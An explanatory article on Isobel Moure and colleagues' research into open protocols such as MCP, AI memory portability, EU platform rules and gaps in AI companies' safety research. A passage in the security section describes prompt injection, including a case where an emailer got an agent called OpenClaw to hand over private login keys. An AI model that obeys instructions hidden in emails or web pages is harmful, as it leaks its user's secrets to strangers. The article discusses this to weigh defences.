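# Isobel Moure on open protocols and disclosure as remedies for AI monopolies

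## Isobel Moure's work and the problem of lock-in through user data

Isobel Moure studies who controls the data and connections that AI products depend on, and which rules would keep AI markets open to newcomers. Moure earned a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and computer science at Barnard College of Columbia University and, according to the author biography in the online magazine AI Frontiers, was a research assistant to Robert Remez. After graduating, Moure joined the AI Disclosures Project, a small research group at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) in New York.

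Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, and Ilan Strauss, an economist, founded the project in 2024. They had earlier studied, with the economist Mariana Mazzucato, how Amazon and Google profit from controlling what users see. Outsiders could not see the operating figures behind those profits, and the project's first aim was to make such figures public for AI before the same thing happened again. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, a 2026 essay in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, O'Reilly writes that interest in regulating AI faded quickly, so the founders looked for other points of leverage and settled on protocols.

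Moure's three main works are all co-written and date from 2025. In July, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argued in *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (2025) that shared technical rules can stop AI companies from trapping users through their data. They expanded the argument in August in an SSRC policy brief, *Protocols and Power* (2025). With varying combinations of O'Reilly, Strauss and the computer scientist Sruly Rosenblat, Moure also co-wrote a study of what AI companies leave out of their published safety research and a proposal for AI disclosure in US company filings.

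Moure is listed first on the protocol essay because the names are in alphabetical order, but the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One* review, from August 2025, credits Moure with leading the writing. Records of Moure's affiliation in mid-2026 differ. The AI Disclosures Project's people page named only O'Reilly, Strauss and Rosenblat in June, while the Social Science Research Council's staff page listed Moure as a researcher in July.

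### Protocols as a kind of disclosure

A protocol is a shared set of technical rules that lets systems built by different parties communicate, and it is open if anyone may use it freely. SMTP, the protocol for email, lets a Gmail user write to someone whose employer runs its own mail server. An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or actions from another. Both can produce interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together, but the owner of a service writes its API and can narrow or close it, whereas no company can withdraw SMTP.

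In O'Reilly's view, which the joint essay adopts, every networking protocol is also a system of disclosures. His example is HTTP, the protocol of the web. When a program requests a page from a web server, it includes its name, and the server may send one response to the Chrome browser and another to curl, a command-line tool. Disclosure usually means a company reporting something about itself to investors or a regulator, but here the information goes to the server, which needs it to choose a response.

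When the AI Disclosures Project republished the essay on 31 July 2025, Strauss introduced it with O'Reilly's contrast between a railroad and a road system. On the railroad, a few companies such as OpenAI run central networks and everyone else pays for metered access. On the roads, openly available models connect through common rules, and anyone who follows them may build without asking permission. Moure and colleagues conclude that laws tend to arrive after a market has taken shape and that companies find ways around them, whereas rules built into the software can make "compliance through disclosure automatic, enforcement continuous".

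This is true only of what a protocol requires. A browser can send a false name, and HTTP cannot check it. An HTTP request also does not reveal how a company ranks products or what it earns from the ranking, which is what O'Reilly and Strauss wanted to know about Amazon. Disclosure between machines makes it easier for a rival to connect, but it does little to help a regulator understand the business, which still requires company reports.

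### The context flywheel

The concern about lock-in starts from the claim that AI models are becoming interchangeable. In mid-2025, Moure and colleagues could point to Kimi K2, a competitive free model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and to OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models based on price or features. If customers can swap the model, companies have to compete on the application around it. Cursor, for example, a code editor that runs on other companies' models, went from nothing to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months.

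On this account, one application is better than another because of its context, the user and project data that lets it fit its answers to a person and a task. Each conversation, uploaded file or edit to a program improves the next answer. Better answers attract more users, who bring more data. The authors call this loop the context flywheel. It locks in individual users. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about a child, a diagnosis and a preferred style of writing would have to start again with a rival, even one with a slightly better model.

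The last step concerns what a company does once its users cannot easily leave. The authors argue that Google, Amazon and Meta first earned Schumpeterian rents, the extra profit a firm earns through innovation, by working better than their competitors, then turned to extracting money from users and suppliers as growth slowed. O'Reilly and Strauss's earlier research gives this some support, since they found that Google and Amazon had pushed paid results above the best unpaid ones. For AI, this step is a forecast. The authors say it could bring weaker safety guardrails, higher prices, less privacy and worse answers.

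They divide context into two layers. Micro-context covers the preferences, language and current question of the person the system is helping. Macro-context is the environment of the task, such as project files and live data feeds. They also distinguish two ways large companies gather context. One is bundling, as when Google builds its Gemini model into Workspace or Microsoft puts Copilot into its office programs, so that a single company sees more of what a user does. The other is offering memory as a feature in its own right. ChatGPT stores personal details and uses them in later replies, and Google's assistant learns a user's writing style to draft their emails.

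The argument is weakest on how much harder it becomes for users to leave. The essay gives examples of companies collecting context but no measurement of this effect. Its account of Cursor is evidence against strong lock-in, since it presents Cursor as proof that a newcomer can beat incumbents "sitting on more user data". The essay's distinction between two layers of context may explain this. Cursor relies mostly on macro-context, and programmers can open their code files in any editor. A profile that ChatGPT has inferred from a year of conversations is much harder to move to another service. If that is right, the flywheel should lock in users of personal assistants more firmly than users of professional tools, except where the project files are stored in a service whose owner restricts access.

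### Whether models have become commodities

The first step of the argument has held up in the cheaper part of the market but not at the top. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have spread widely. In November 2026, according to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customize. The chairs cited the maker of Cursor as one example.

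The strongest public models, however, come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not release these models' weights, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Even these two are imperfect substitutes. The research group Epoch AI found that month that they roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, but when it graded them by hand on tasks from its own work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

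An episode in the 2025 essay was already hard to reconcile with the premise. When OpenAI was set to buy the coding application Windsurf, Anthropic temporarily cut off Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. The authors cite this as a sign that model developers may resist interoperability. But in a true commodity market, a customer who loses one supplier switches to another, and the loss of Claude would hardly have been worth reporting.

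The essay's closing claim, that control over context and "not raw model power" will decide the commercial race, therefore looks too strong in late 2026. Context can still keep users from switching whether or not models are equal, since a rival with a somewhat better model has to make up for everything the old application knows. But an open protocol can do less about lock-in when models differ, because a business may depend on one company for both its stored context and its model, and a protocol reduces only the dependence on stored context.

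O'Reilly has come to share some of this worry. In the summer of 2026, he warned that labs are moving more of a model's behavior out of settings that developers can edit and into the weights, turning the model into an appliance that customers rent. He still holds that opening access to context opens the market, whichever kind of model is used.

### How the Model Context Protocol works

The paper's main example of an open protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP client is the part of an AI application, such as Claude or Cursor, that makes requests. An MCP server is a program that offers a service's data and actions. GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs a server through which models can read and change those projects.

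The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to help prepare for a meeting. The application gets a list of tools from each connected server, with their names, plain-language descriptions and required inputs, and passes it to the model. The model selects a tool, such as a calendar search, and the application sends the server the tool's name and the search terms. The server fetches the answer, usually through the service's existing API, and sends it back. The model uses the result to select the next call, which might be for recent Slack messages, related emails or documents in Google Drive.

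Early versions of MCP opened with a handshake and then kept a session running, so later requests had to reach the same machine or one that shared its records. The version released on 28 July 2026 dropped the session (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and a statement of what the client can do, and any available machine can answer it. This is a clear example of O'Reilly's functional disclosure, because the exchange depends on the client identifying itself in every request.

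The economic case for such a protocol is that it reduces the number of integrations developers must build. If each of *m* applications needs its own connector to each of *n* services, developers must build up to *m* × *n* connectors. With a shared protocol, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of *m* + *n* implementations. For 20 applications and 50 services, that is 70 implementations instead of up to 1,000 connectors. Newcomers gain the most, because the developer of a twenty-first application needs to build only one client, instead of 50 connectors, to match the others. In a conference talk summarized by the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP co-creator David Soria Parra said developers adopted the protocol because writing the same integrations over and over was miserable.

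Easy connections do not guarantee competition, as Moure and colleagues concede. Anyone could build a browser on HTTP or a mail service on SMTP, but Google still came to dominate both markets through better products and the links between them. MCP also gives access only to the data that a service's owner chooses to expose.

### Adoption and control

MCP has spread quickly, though each count of its servers uses a different list. The July 2025 essay cited "well over 5,000". Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers that December. Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found 21,643 in the official registry in August 2026, of which 2,548 pointed to code repositories that no longer resolved. Monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP rose from 97 million in December 2025,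 counting two programming languages, to nearly half a billion in July 2026, counting four. Many of those downloads happen automatically when developers install OpenAI's kit for building agents or the popular LangChain toolkit, so they don't reflect a decision about MCP.

Use has grown too. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that by August 2026, tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level. This settles whether Anthropic's rivals would accept a protocol Anthropic had created, which was still an open question in 2025. It is weaker evidence on lock-in, since none of these figures measures how easily anyone switches. The authors had warned that MCP might increase the use of the incumbents' chatbots by giving them more tools, and the size of the growth in ChatGPT fits that warning.

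Activity may also gather around a few servers. In *MCP in Practice* (2025), a follow-up with Moure as fourth author, Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues counted the GitHub stars given to 2,874 servers from one directory. The top ten held 45.7% of all stars. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that stars resemble bookmarks more than usage records, so the figure measures developers' attention more than their use of the servers. Several of the leading servers can run on a developer's own computer, where no company can cut them off. Still, the researchers warn that without safeguards protocols "may simply relocate bottlenecks".

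Hosting is one candidate for a new bottleneck. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 remote servers and traced 65 of them to Cloudflare's network. The standard index of concentration, which is the sum of squared market shares and has a maximum of 1, is 0.736 for this sample. Anything above 0.25 counts as highly concentrated. The sample is small, and 56 of the 76 servers came from one commercial registry that hosts all its reachable servers on its own domain, so the true figure could be much lower.

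Anthropic has given up formal control of MCP. On 9 December 2025, it donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software (Soria Parra, 2025, *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. By October 2026 it had 305 members, including Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

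The move left the protocol's maintainers in charge of technical decisions. They have since committed to giving at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, according to McCaffrey (2026) in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*. That protects small developers from sudden changes. O'Reilly calls the protocol's new home "at least a partial guarantee" of independence, which seems fair. Several of the companies funding the foundation are the ones whose hold over user data the essay's proposals are meant to weaken, and membership does not oblige them to share any of it.

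### Authorization and security

An AI application that can read a person's email and act on it needs proof that the person agreed. The July 2025 essay argued that weak security had slowed MCP's impact, and that logging in to outside servers remained a separate *m* × *n* problem. MCP handles this authorization with OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard behind many "log in with Google" buttons.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, a server refuses a request without credentials and directs the client to an authorization server. The client opens a browser window there, and the user logs in and approves access. The authorization server issues an access token, which the client attaches to every later request. A token can be limited in scope, for instance to read-only access to files, and a server must reject tokens meant for a different server. Since July 2026,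 clients must also check that the authorization server's identity, where the reply states it, matches the one they expected. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that none of these ideas is new and that the revision mainly spells out who has to trust whom. An optional extension lets an employer decide centrally which servers its staff may use, which removes some of the work of authorizing each client for each server separately.

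All of this is optional, and practice varies widely. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 servers that researchers found on the open internet in July 2026, and 91.8% lacked OAuth. By contrast, 63 of the 76 servers in Sohail's sample required credentials, because the registry that supplied most of them requires a login for everything it hosts. Kraishan examined the source code of 14,353 servers instead of contacting them, and flagged 9.57% for accepting network connections without authentication. A manual check confirmed 30 of 42 such flags. The three studies covered different populations, so they cannot be combined into a single rate, and a server that offers only public documents has little need for a login. Sohail's result suggests that a hosting company's defaults matter more than an optional clause in the specification.

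Security may also prove to be the main reason for keeping MCP. Moure and colleagues noted in 2025 that ordinary code can be more efficient for repeated tasks. By September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) saw almost no reason for a coding agent with unrestricted internet access to use MCP, since such an agent can call APIs directly. His case for the protocol was that it makes it much easier to limit which services an agent reaches, to keep passwords and keys away from the agent, and to log what it does.

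Kraishan's comparison of successive versions of 8,900 servers poses the most difficulty for the view of protocols as disclosures. About half changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% did so silently, keeping the same identifiers while the description or destination changed. In 370 cases the server's address moved to a different host under the same registered name. The official registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools, so it does not show when what a tool does has changed. The protocol also does not notify clients that have already installed a server when its address moves.

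## Open data access, portable memory and rules on data use

MCP gives access only to the data that a service's owner chooses to expose, so Moure and colleagues see it as only part of the solution. Their August 2025 brief adds three measures aimed at the companies that hold the data.

### How platforms limit access

An API's owner can withdraw it or make it much less useful. Reddit, Twitter and Meta put APIs behind paywalls or shut them down. Glean makes software that draws on a business's documents and messages. Moure and colleagues say that Salesforce (which owns Slack), Atlassian and Notion limited Glean's access while launching competing products. Slack's new limits were meant to restrict how language models use the app, but Moure and colleagues expected them to hurt developers in general.

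An owner can also keep an API open but leave out the most useful data. Platforms commonly share posts and files but not the profile they have inferred from a person's behavior. Meta personalizes its chatbot with Facebook and Instagram history, but in 2025 no outside developer could fetch the same profile. OpenAI didn't let other services use ChatGPT's memory, even when a user was willing to share it. A newcomer could connect to all the same services and still have much less information about its users.

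The paper's other example is Anthropic's cut-off of Windsurf. None of the three remedies would have prevented it, because Windsurf lost direct access to a model, not to its users' data.

Google's dominance in email and browsers, an example the paper itself gives, is the best historical evidence against relying on protocols alone. Data access would weaken one source of that dominance, the links between Google's products, by letting rivals read a user's calendar, documents and contacts as easily as Google can. It would not affect the other source, better products, and arguably it shouldn't.

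Email is also a reason to doubt that data access would do much to increase competition. Gmail users have long been able to read their mail in another company's program and download copies of it, yet Gmail has kept its lead. The ability to leave does little for competition unless a rival gives people a reason to switch.

### What the authors propose

The largest proposal is a duty on platforms to open their APIs. With a user's consent, accredited developers could read that user's data free of charge, in real time for data in current use and in batches for older records. The duty would start with the companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, a legal label for the largest platforms, and with the major AI developers that hold users' memory. It would cover three kinds of data:

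- Provided data, which users knowingly supply, such as profiles, settings and uploaded files.
- Observed data, which users generate by using the service, such as clicks, usage logs and purchases.
- Functionally necessary inferences, meaning conclusions the company has drawn that materially shape the service. AI memory is the main example.

The authors also want write access, narrow in scope and limited in time, so that an application can send an email, schedule a meeting or update a customer record for its user. But they would start with read access, which seems right, since it is harder to undo an action than to revoke access to a file.

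The second measure would make AI memory portable, so users could move it to another application. MCP's design already permits this, because an AI application can act as a client to request information and as a server to share its own. Memory could be stored in a central hub the user chooses, or each application could keep its own memory and let others query it. A mix is also possible, with some memory kept locally and the rest synced with the hub. A hub would be the easiest for users to manage, but its operator would hold conversations from every assistant a person uses. The hub would be an obvious target for attackers and might become a gatekeeper itself.

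Companies have little commercial reason to do any of this. To lower the cost, the paper proposes a standard "memory server profile" that would set the data fields, permissions, form of consent and security requirements. It would also have regulators confirm that existing portability rights cover AI memory. If all this fails, it suggests that competition authorities explore treating the forced use of a company's own memory store as illegal tying, which means making customers take one product to get another. That looks like a hard case to win, because tying normally requires two separate products and OpenAI could argue that memory is a feature of ChatGPT.

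The third measure limits how companies may use the data they hold. A data firewall would let an assistant use a person's vegetarian diet to suggest restaurants, but stop it from mining therapy-like conversations to target advertisements. Erasure rights would let users review, correct and delete what an assistant has learned. ChatGPT already offered a basic form of this in 2025. Privacy defaults would turn off long-term memory when the system detects a question about health, money problems or a personal crisis, unless the user chooses otherwise.

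Erasure becomes harder once memory is portable. A person who has copied a profile to three assistants has to delete it in all three.

### Moving from one assistant to another

Suppose someone has spent a year planning a house renovation with ChatGPT and wants to try Claude. *The Memory Walled Garden* (Social Science Research Council, 2025) explains that ChatGPT at the time used two kinds of memory, a list of saved facts that the user could edit and the user's chat history. For chat history, the application gave the model the user's own messages from roughly the last 20 to 40 conversations at the start of each new one. This takes more computation than saved facts but gives the model much more information about the user.

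In October 2025, a user moving their chat history from ChatGPT to Claude had to find the export option in ChatGPT's settings, request an email, download a file and load it into Claude. A long history could be more text than a model can take in at once. The file also missed anything the user told ChatGPT after the export. Third-party memory servers didn't solve this, because none of the five the Council surveyed could read the conversations saved in the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

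Under the proposed rules, Claude would send the user to a ChatGPT login page, much as MCP clients already do for other services. The user might approve the renovation conversations but hold back several about a divorce. ChatGPT would transfer the approved conversations, the saved facts and relevant inferences, such as a preference for cheap materials and short answers. Claude could also get permission to read the builder's emails in Gmail and, for two months, to add appointments to a calendar. If the user went back to ChatGPT for a week, Claude would also receive the new renovation conversations. Neither company could use the divorce conversations to target advertising.

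Anthropic made part of this easier in early 2026 by introducing a tool for importing memory into Claude. But companies already have a reason to support imports, which help them win users from rivals. The proposal would place the obligation on the company that stands to lose the user, and would require access that continues after the first transfer. That would let people use two assistants side by side, which a one-time import does not.

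### The open-banking precedent

Moure and colleagues base much of their case on banking, where customers already authorize outside companies to use sensitive data. PSD2, the EU's payments directive, requires banks to give licensed financial technology companies free, real-time access to core account data (read access) and to let them start payments on a customer's behalf (write access). Developers must meet security standards before getting a license.

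Bank data sharing developed differently in the United States. Financial apps first used "screen scraping", logging in as the customer and copying what appeared on the page. Banks then began signing separate API deals with individual companies. To avoid hundreds of such contracts, the industry formed the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), which maintains a common API standard. By the time of the brief, 114 million customer connections used FDX-aligned APIs, and the standard covered 660 data elements. However, FDX does not include payments, and because it is voluntary, it does not oblige any bank to share data.

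The success of FDX is weaker support for the authors' proposals than it first appears. US banks had a reason to cooperate, because scraping was already extracting the data less securely. The authors add that government guidance from 2017 and 2018 encouraged sharing, and that the US consumer finance regulator formally recognized FDX in January 2025. An AI company faces less such pressure if outsiders can't reach its memory. If banking is the model, AI memory probably needs something closer to PSD2.

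Even in banking, the arrangement was under strain. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, complained that intermediaries created security risks and overloaded the banks' systems, and fintech companies were protesting JPMorgan's plans to charge for data. The authors reply that accreditation, limits on data requests and clear liability rules can address these concerns, but they concede in a footnote that US open banking "may be moving backwards now".

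Another difference, which the paper acknowledges, is that bank records are fairly uniform, whereas AI context includes code, conversations, preferences and habits. Someone would have to decide what counts as "core user context" for each type of service, and revise the list as products change.

### What the Digital Markets Act covers

Isobel Moure and coauthors call the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates gatekeepers, an ideal testing ground. They are right about much of what Article 6(9) requires. A gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorize, free and continuous access to data that the user provided or generated through activity on the service. The article does not mention APIs, but draft guidelines from the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (2025) name them as a suitable method. Under the draft, users could choose which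 kinds of data to transfer and keep the transfer running for as long as they use the service.

The brief also mistakenly says the DMA has provisions for inferred data. Within Article 6, the word "inferred" appears only in paragraph 2, which stops gatekeepers from using business customers' private data to compete with them but gives users no right to take a profile elsewhere. The draft guidelines explicitly exclude "derived or inferred data" from Article 6(9). The brief itself acknowledges in a footnote that portability rights typically exclude such data.

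Elsewhere the brief cites Article 6(10), but that article serves business users. A merchant could use it to obtain data about its own sales on a platform, with its customers' consent where the data is personal. Article 6(9) is the relevant article for someone changing assistants. The table compares it with the brief's proposal and with Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

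| | Provided data | Observed data | Inferred profile | Continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moure and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it shapes the service | Yes |
| DMA Article 6(9), as the draft guidelines read it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| GDPR Article 20 | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Not required |

California's privacy law goes further in one respect, by treating inferences as personal information that a company must disclose on request. However, a right to see a profile is weaker than a right to have it sent to a competitor.

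Excluding inferred data may matter less for AI memory than the authors' emphasis on inferred profiles suggests. A user's messages are provided data, and facts the user asked the assistant to save probably count too, since the draft covers data created at a user's request, such as saved playlists. A new assistant with the full chat history could draw its own inferences. The exclusion matters more for a company like Meta, whose profile of a person may draw on years of activity across several services.

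A larger obstacle is that Article 6(9) applies only to services the Commission has listed when designating a gatekeeper. It also does not give other applications any right to act for the user. Under Article 12 of the DMA, the Commission can extend the kinds of data covered through a delegated act after a market investigation, without a new law. The paper does not mention this route, which looks more promising for inferred data than the text it relies on.

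The Commission expected to publish the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026).

### European action in 2026

European regulators have since acted against gatekeeping in AI, mostly by opening platforms to rival assistants. In June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp available to competing AI chatbots, free of charge, until the Commission finishes an investigation, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). Moure and coauthors had described this access risk a year earlier. A chatbot that reaches people through WhatsApp depends on Meta, which has its own chatbot.

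On 16 July, the Commission issued two binding decisions against Google under the DMA. Google must let rival assistants use Android's system features on equal terms with Gemini by June 2027, and must share anonymized search data with competitors by the end of 2026 (Gizchina, *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant*, 2026). The Android decision covers 11 features (Sweezy, *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*, 2026). Access to these features is closer to the authors' write access than anything in Article 6(9), because it concerns what an assistant can do on the phone. The search data helps competitors build better search products, but because it is anonymized, a new assistant cannot learn anything about a particular user from it.

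On 31 August, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the stricter rules that now apply to OpenAI, which include duties to carry out risk assessments, undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The designation does not oblige OpenAI to let users move their memory to another service.

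More may follow, since the Commission made AI and cloud services priorities in its first review of the DMA in April 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes first review of the DMA*. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the accompanying staff document identifies interoperability between operating systems and AI chatbots as an issue. The Commission also credits the DMA with new data portability tools. *The Memory Walled Garden* is more critical of such tools because they leave people to move their own data between applications. It doubts that portability rights have made European consumers or producers better off.

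### Privacy, security and investment

All three remedies depend on the user's consent, but an inbox or a group chat also contains other people's words. The draft DMA guidelines would require gatekeepers to transfer this material when it is part of the user's data, provide tools for leaving it out, and let people see who had received their information. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that the draft treats the risks of portability less rigorously than those of sharing search data. The firewalls and privacy defaults that the authors propose protect the person who uses the assistant, but do much less for a friend who once sent that person a confidential email.

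The proposed security measures, again taken from banking, are to accredit developers, limit requests and settle who is liable. These address dishonest or careless developers but not prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI model in ordinary-looking text. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, a February 2026 post in the AI Disclosures Project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, describes how the head of one AI company emailed OpenClaw, an agent that can run with unrestricted access to a user's computer, and got private login keys out of it in five minutes.

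Anyone can email a stranger, so an accredited assistant with permission to read a person's inbox and send messages from it would be exposed to malicious emails even if its developer met all the license's requirements. Narrow, temporary permissions limit the damage, which is a good reason to keep that part of the proposal and to delay write access for the most sensitive services.

A company might also object that it has little reason to invest in good memory if competitors can collect the results for free. Moure and colleagues expect platforms to complain that open APIs undermine their business models, but accreditation and liability rules don't address that complaint. *The Memory Walled Garden* gives a better answer, which is that sharing memory would help developers build new kinds of applications and so enlarge the whole market. For example, a coding tool that could read someone's ChatGPT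 history might understand a project sooner. This is plausible, but the authors have no evidence yet on whether the gain would outweigh the weaker incentive to invest. The objection is stronger for inferred profiles, which take a company work to produce, than for messages that users wrote themselves. A reasonable compromise would be free access to the messages and a regulated fee for the profiles.

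### Publishers who want to limit access

The project is more sympathetic to website owners who want to control what AI agents read. *Dangerously Skip Permissions* opposes scraping because it takes writers' work without payment and because comments or advertisements on a page built for humans may carry hidden instructions. It proposes that publishers send clean text to agents through MCP or a similar protocol. Publishers would state their terms in Really Simple Licensing, a machine-readable format, and agents would pay by subscription or per item. The post acknowledges that this leaves the problems of email and interactive content unsolved.

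Paying publishers for their content is compatible with giving users free access to their own data, as long as it is clear whose data it is. That is clear for articles a newspaper owns and messages a user wrote, but less clear for a Reddit thread, which is the work of many people. The brief counts Reddit's API paywall as gatekeeping, but the person who authorizes an assistant to read a thread may have written only one comment in it. Under the brief's principle that data should follow the user it came from, that person should be able to take the comment for free, but the principle doesn't establish who may charge for the rest of the thread.

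## What AI companies' published safety research leaves out

Researchers, as well as users, need data that AI platforms hold. To find out whether a chatbot misleads patients or encourages dependence, a researcher has to see how people use it, and usually only the company running it has the records. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that the leading companies publish very little about their systems in everyday use, and they propose giving outsiders access to some of the records. The peer-reviewed version, published in *IEEE Access* in 2026, uses the same sample, so its evidence also ends in March 2025.

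### How the authors counted papers

The sample contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each has an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database, which the researchers searched for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had no Anthropic papers, so they added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models.

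To find work on safety and reliability, the researchers first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "trust". They then used an OpenAI model to screen out irrelevant papers by title and abstract, which left 1,178. The model also sorted the papers into eight categories, including alignment (making a model behave as people intend), testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. The paper names o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini in different places as the classifier, and it describes no check of the labels against human judgment.

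Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the study divides credit for each paper according to each institution's share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI receives credit for half the paper and half its citations. This method, called fractional authorship, stops a paper with dozens of authors from counting in full for every institution involved.

### What they found

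After this adjustment, the universities had 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers drew more citations, 119,845 against 78,858. Google DeepMind alone had 69,453, more than the top four universities combined. Companies also devoted slightly more of their output to safety and reliability, 16% against 12%, but they concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent in the universities' work.

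A separate keyword search for eight high-risk topics and settings matched 67 company papers (4% of the companies' generative AI research) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities'). The table gives the adjusted counts and each topic's share of each group's papers.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
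| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behavioral risks | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The paper lists 57 university papers on medicine in its text and 53 in its table, a difference too small to matter. The table's behavioral row covers persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user. None of the papers in that row dealt with addiction or emotional relationships with chatbots, even though Character.AI was already facing lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

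Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. Without those two topics, the companies' share is slightly higher than the universities', at about 3.5% against 3.2%. The gap in medicine may exist partly because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington all have medical schools. Companies published twice as much on accuracy as universities did, in proportion to their output. The data are therefore better evidence of a general shortage of research on these topics than of a shortage specific to companies.

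### How much the counts can support

The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a post summarizing the study, wrongly states that 96% of corporate "safety" outputs stop at pre-deployment concerns. The study also gives the percentage of papers on each topic that count as safety research. Applying those percentages to the table yields roughly 114 of the 693 adjusted safety papers, or about 16%, for companies and universities together.

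The 4% figure measures papers' topics, not whether they studied a system in use. A paper on hallucinations may test only an unreleased model, and a paper on live monitoring may contain none of the keywords. The study also used two AI models to sort the testing and evaluation papers, and only about 15–35% dealt substantively with deployed systems, with little difference between companies and universities. Many papers remained unclassified, but this estimate is closer than the 4% to what the study set out to measure.

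Some keywords are also too narrow. The terms listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper about patients or diagnosis. Other terms are too broad. Only 18% of the finance papers count as safety research, and many of the rest may use language models only to analyze markets.

Correcting two known omissions in the sample would strengthen the finding about corporate influence. The sample includes OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, only as an early version with no citation data. It also lacks papers that appear only on Meta's website. Because the OpenAI paper is alignment research, counting its citations would make the companies' citations look even more concentrated in that area.

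Companies also do work they never publish. Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind was slowing its research releases to protect its competitive position. A shortage of papers leaves outsiders with little to learn from, which is enough to support their case for access, even though it cannot prove that a company ignores the harms of its products.

Later work has found a similar shortage in other samples. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety research, 0.8% drew on deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. They did not compare companies with universities, and they defined safety narrowly, classifying most work on social bias as ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) likewise finds that AI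 ethics papers concentrate on the social effects of deployment, while only AI safety papers use terms for catastrophic risk. A narrower definition of safety therefore makes the deployment gap look wider.

### Two explanations for the gap

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap to commercial incentives and concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. The commercial explanation has better support. A study showing that a chatbot manipulates its users could put off customers and help people suing the company. But research that makes a model more accurate or obedient makes it easier to sell, which is consistent with the companies' relatively high output on accuracy.

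In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, along with 248 later sources, from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on bias, privacy, environmental costs and other social effects. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. Reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

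Reuel and colleagues interviewed only ten people and attribute some gaps, such as those on privacy and labor, to a lack of reliable methods. Commercial incentives also cannot explain why universities published so little. Strauss and colleagues' explanation, that universities cannot get the data, is plausible.

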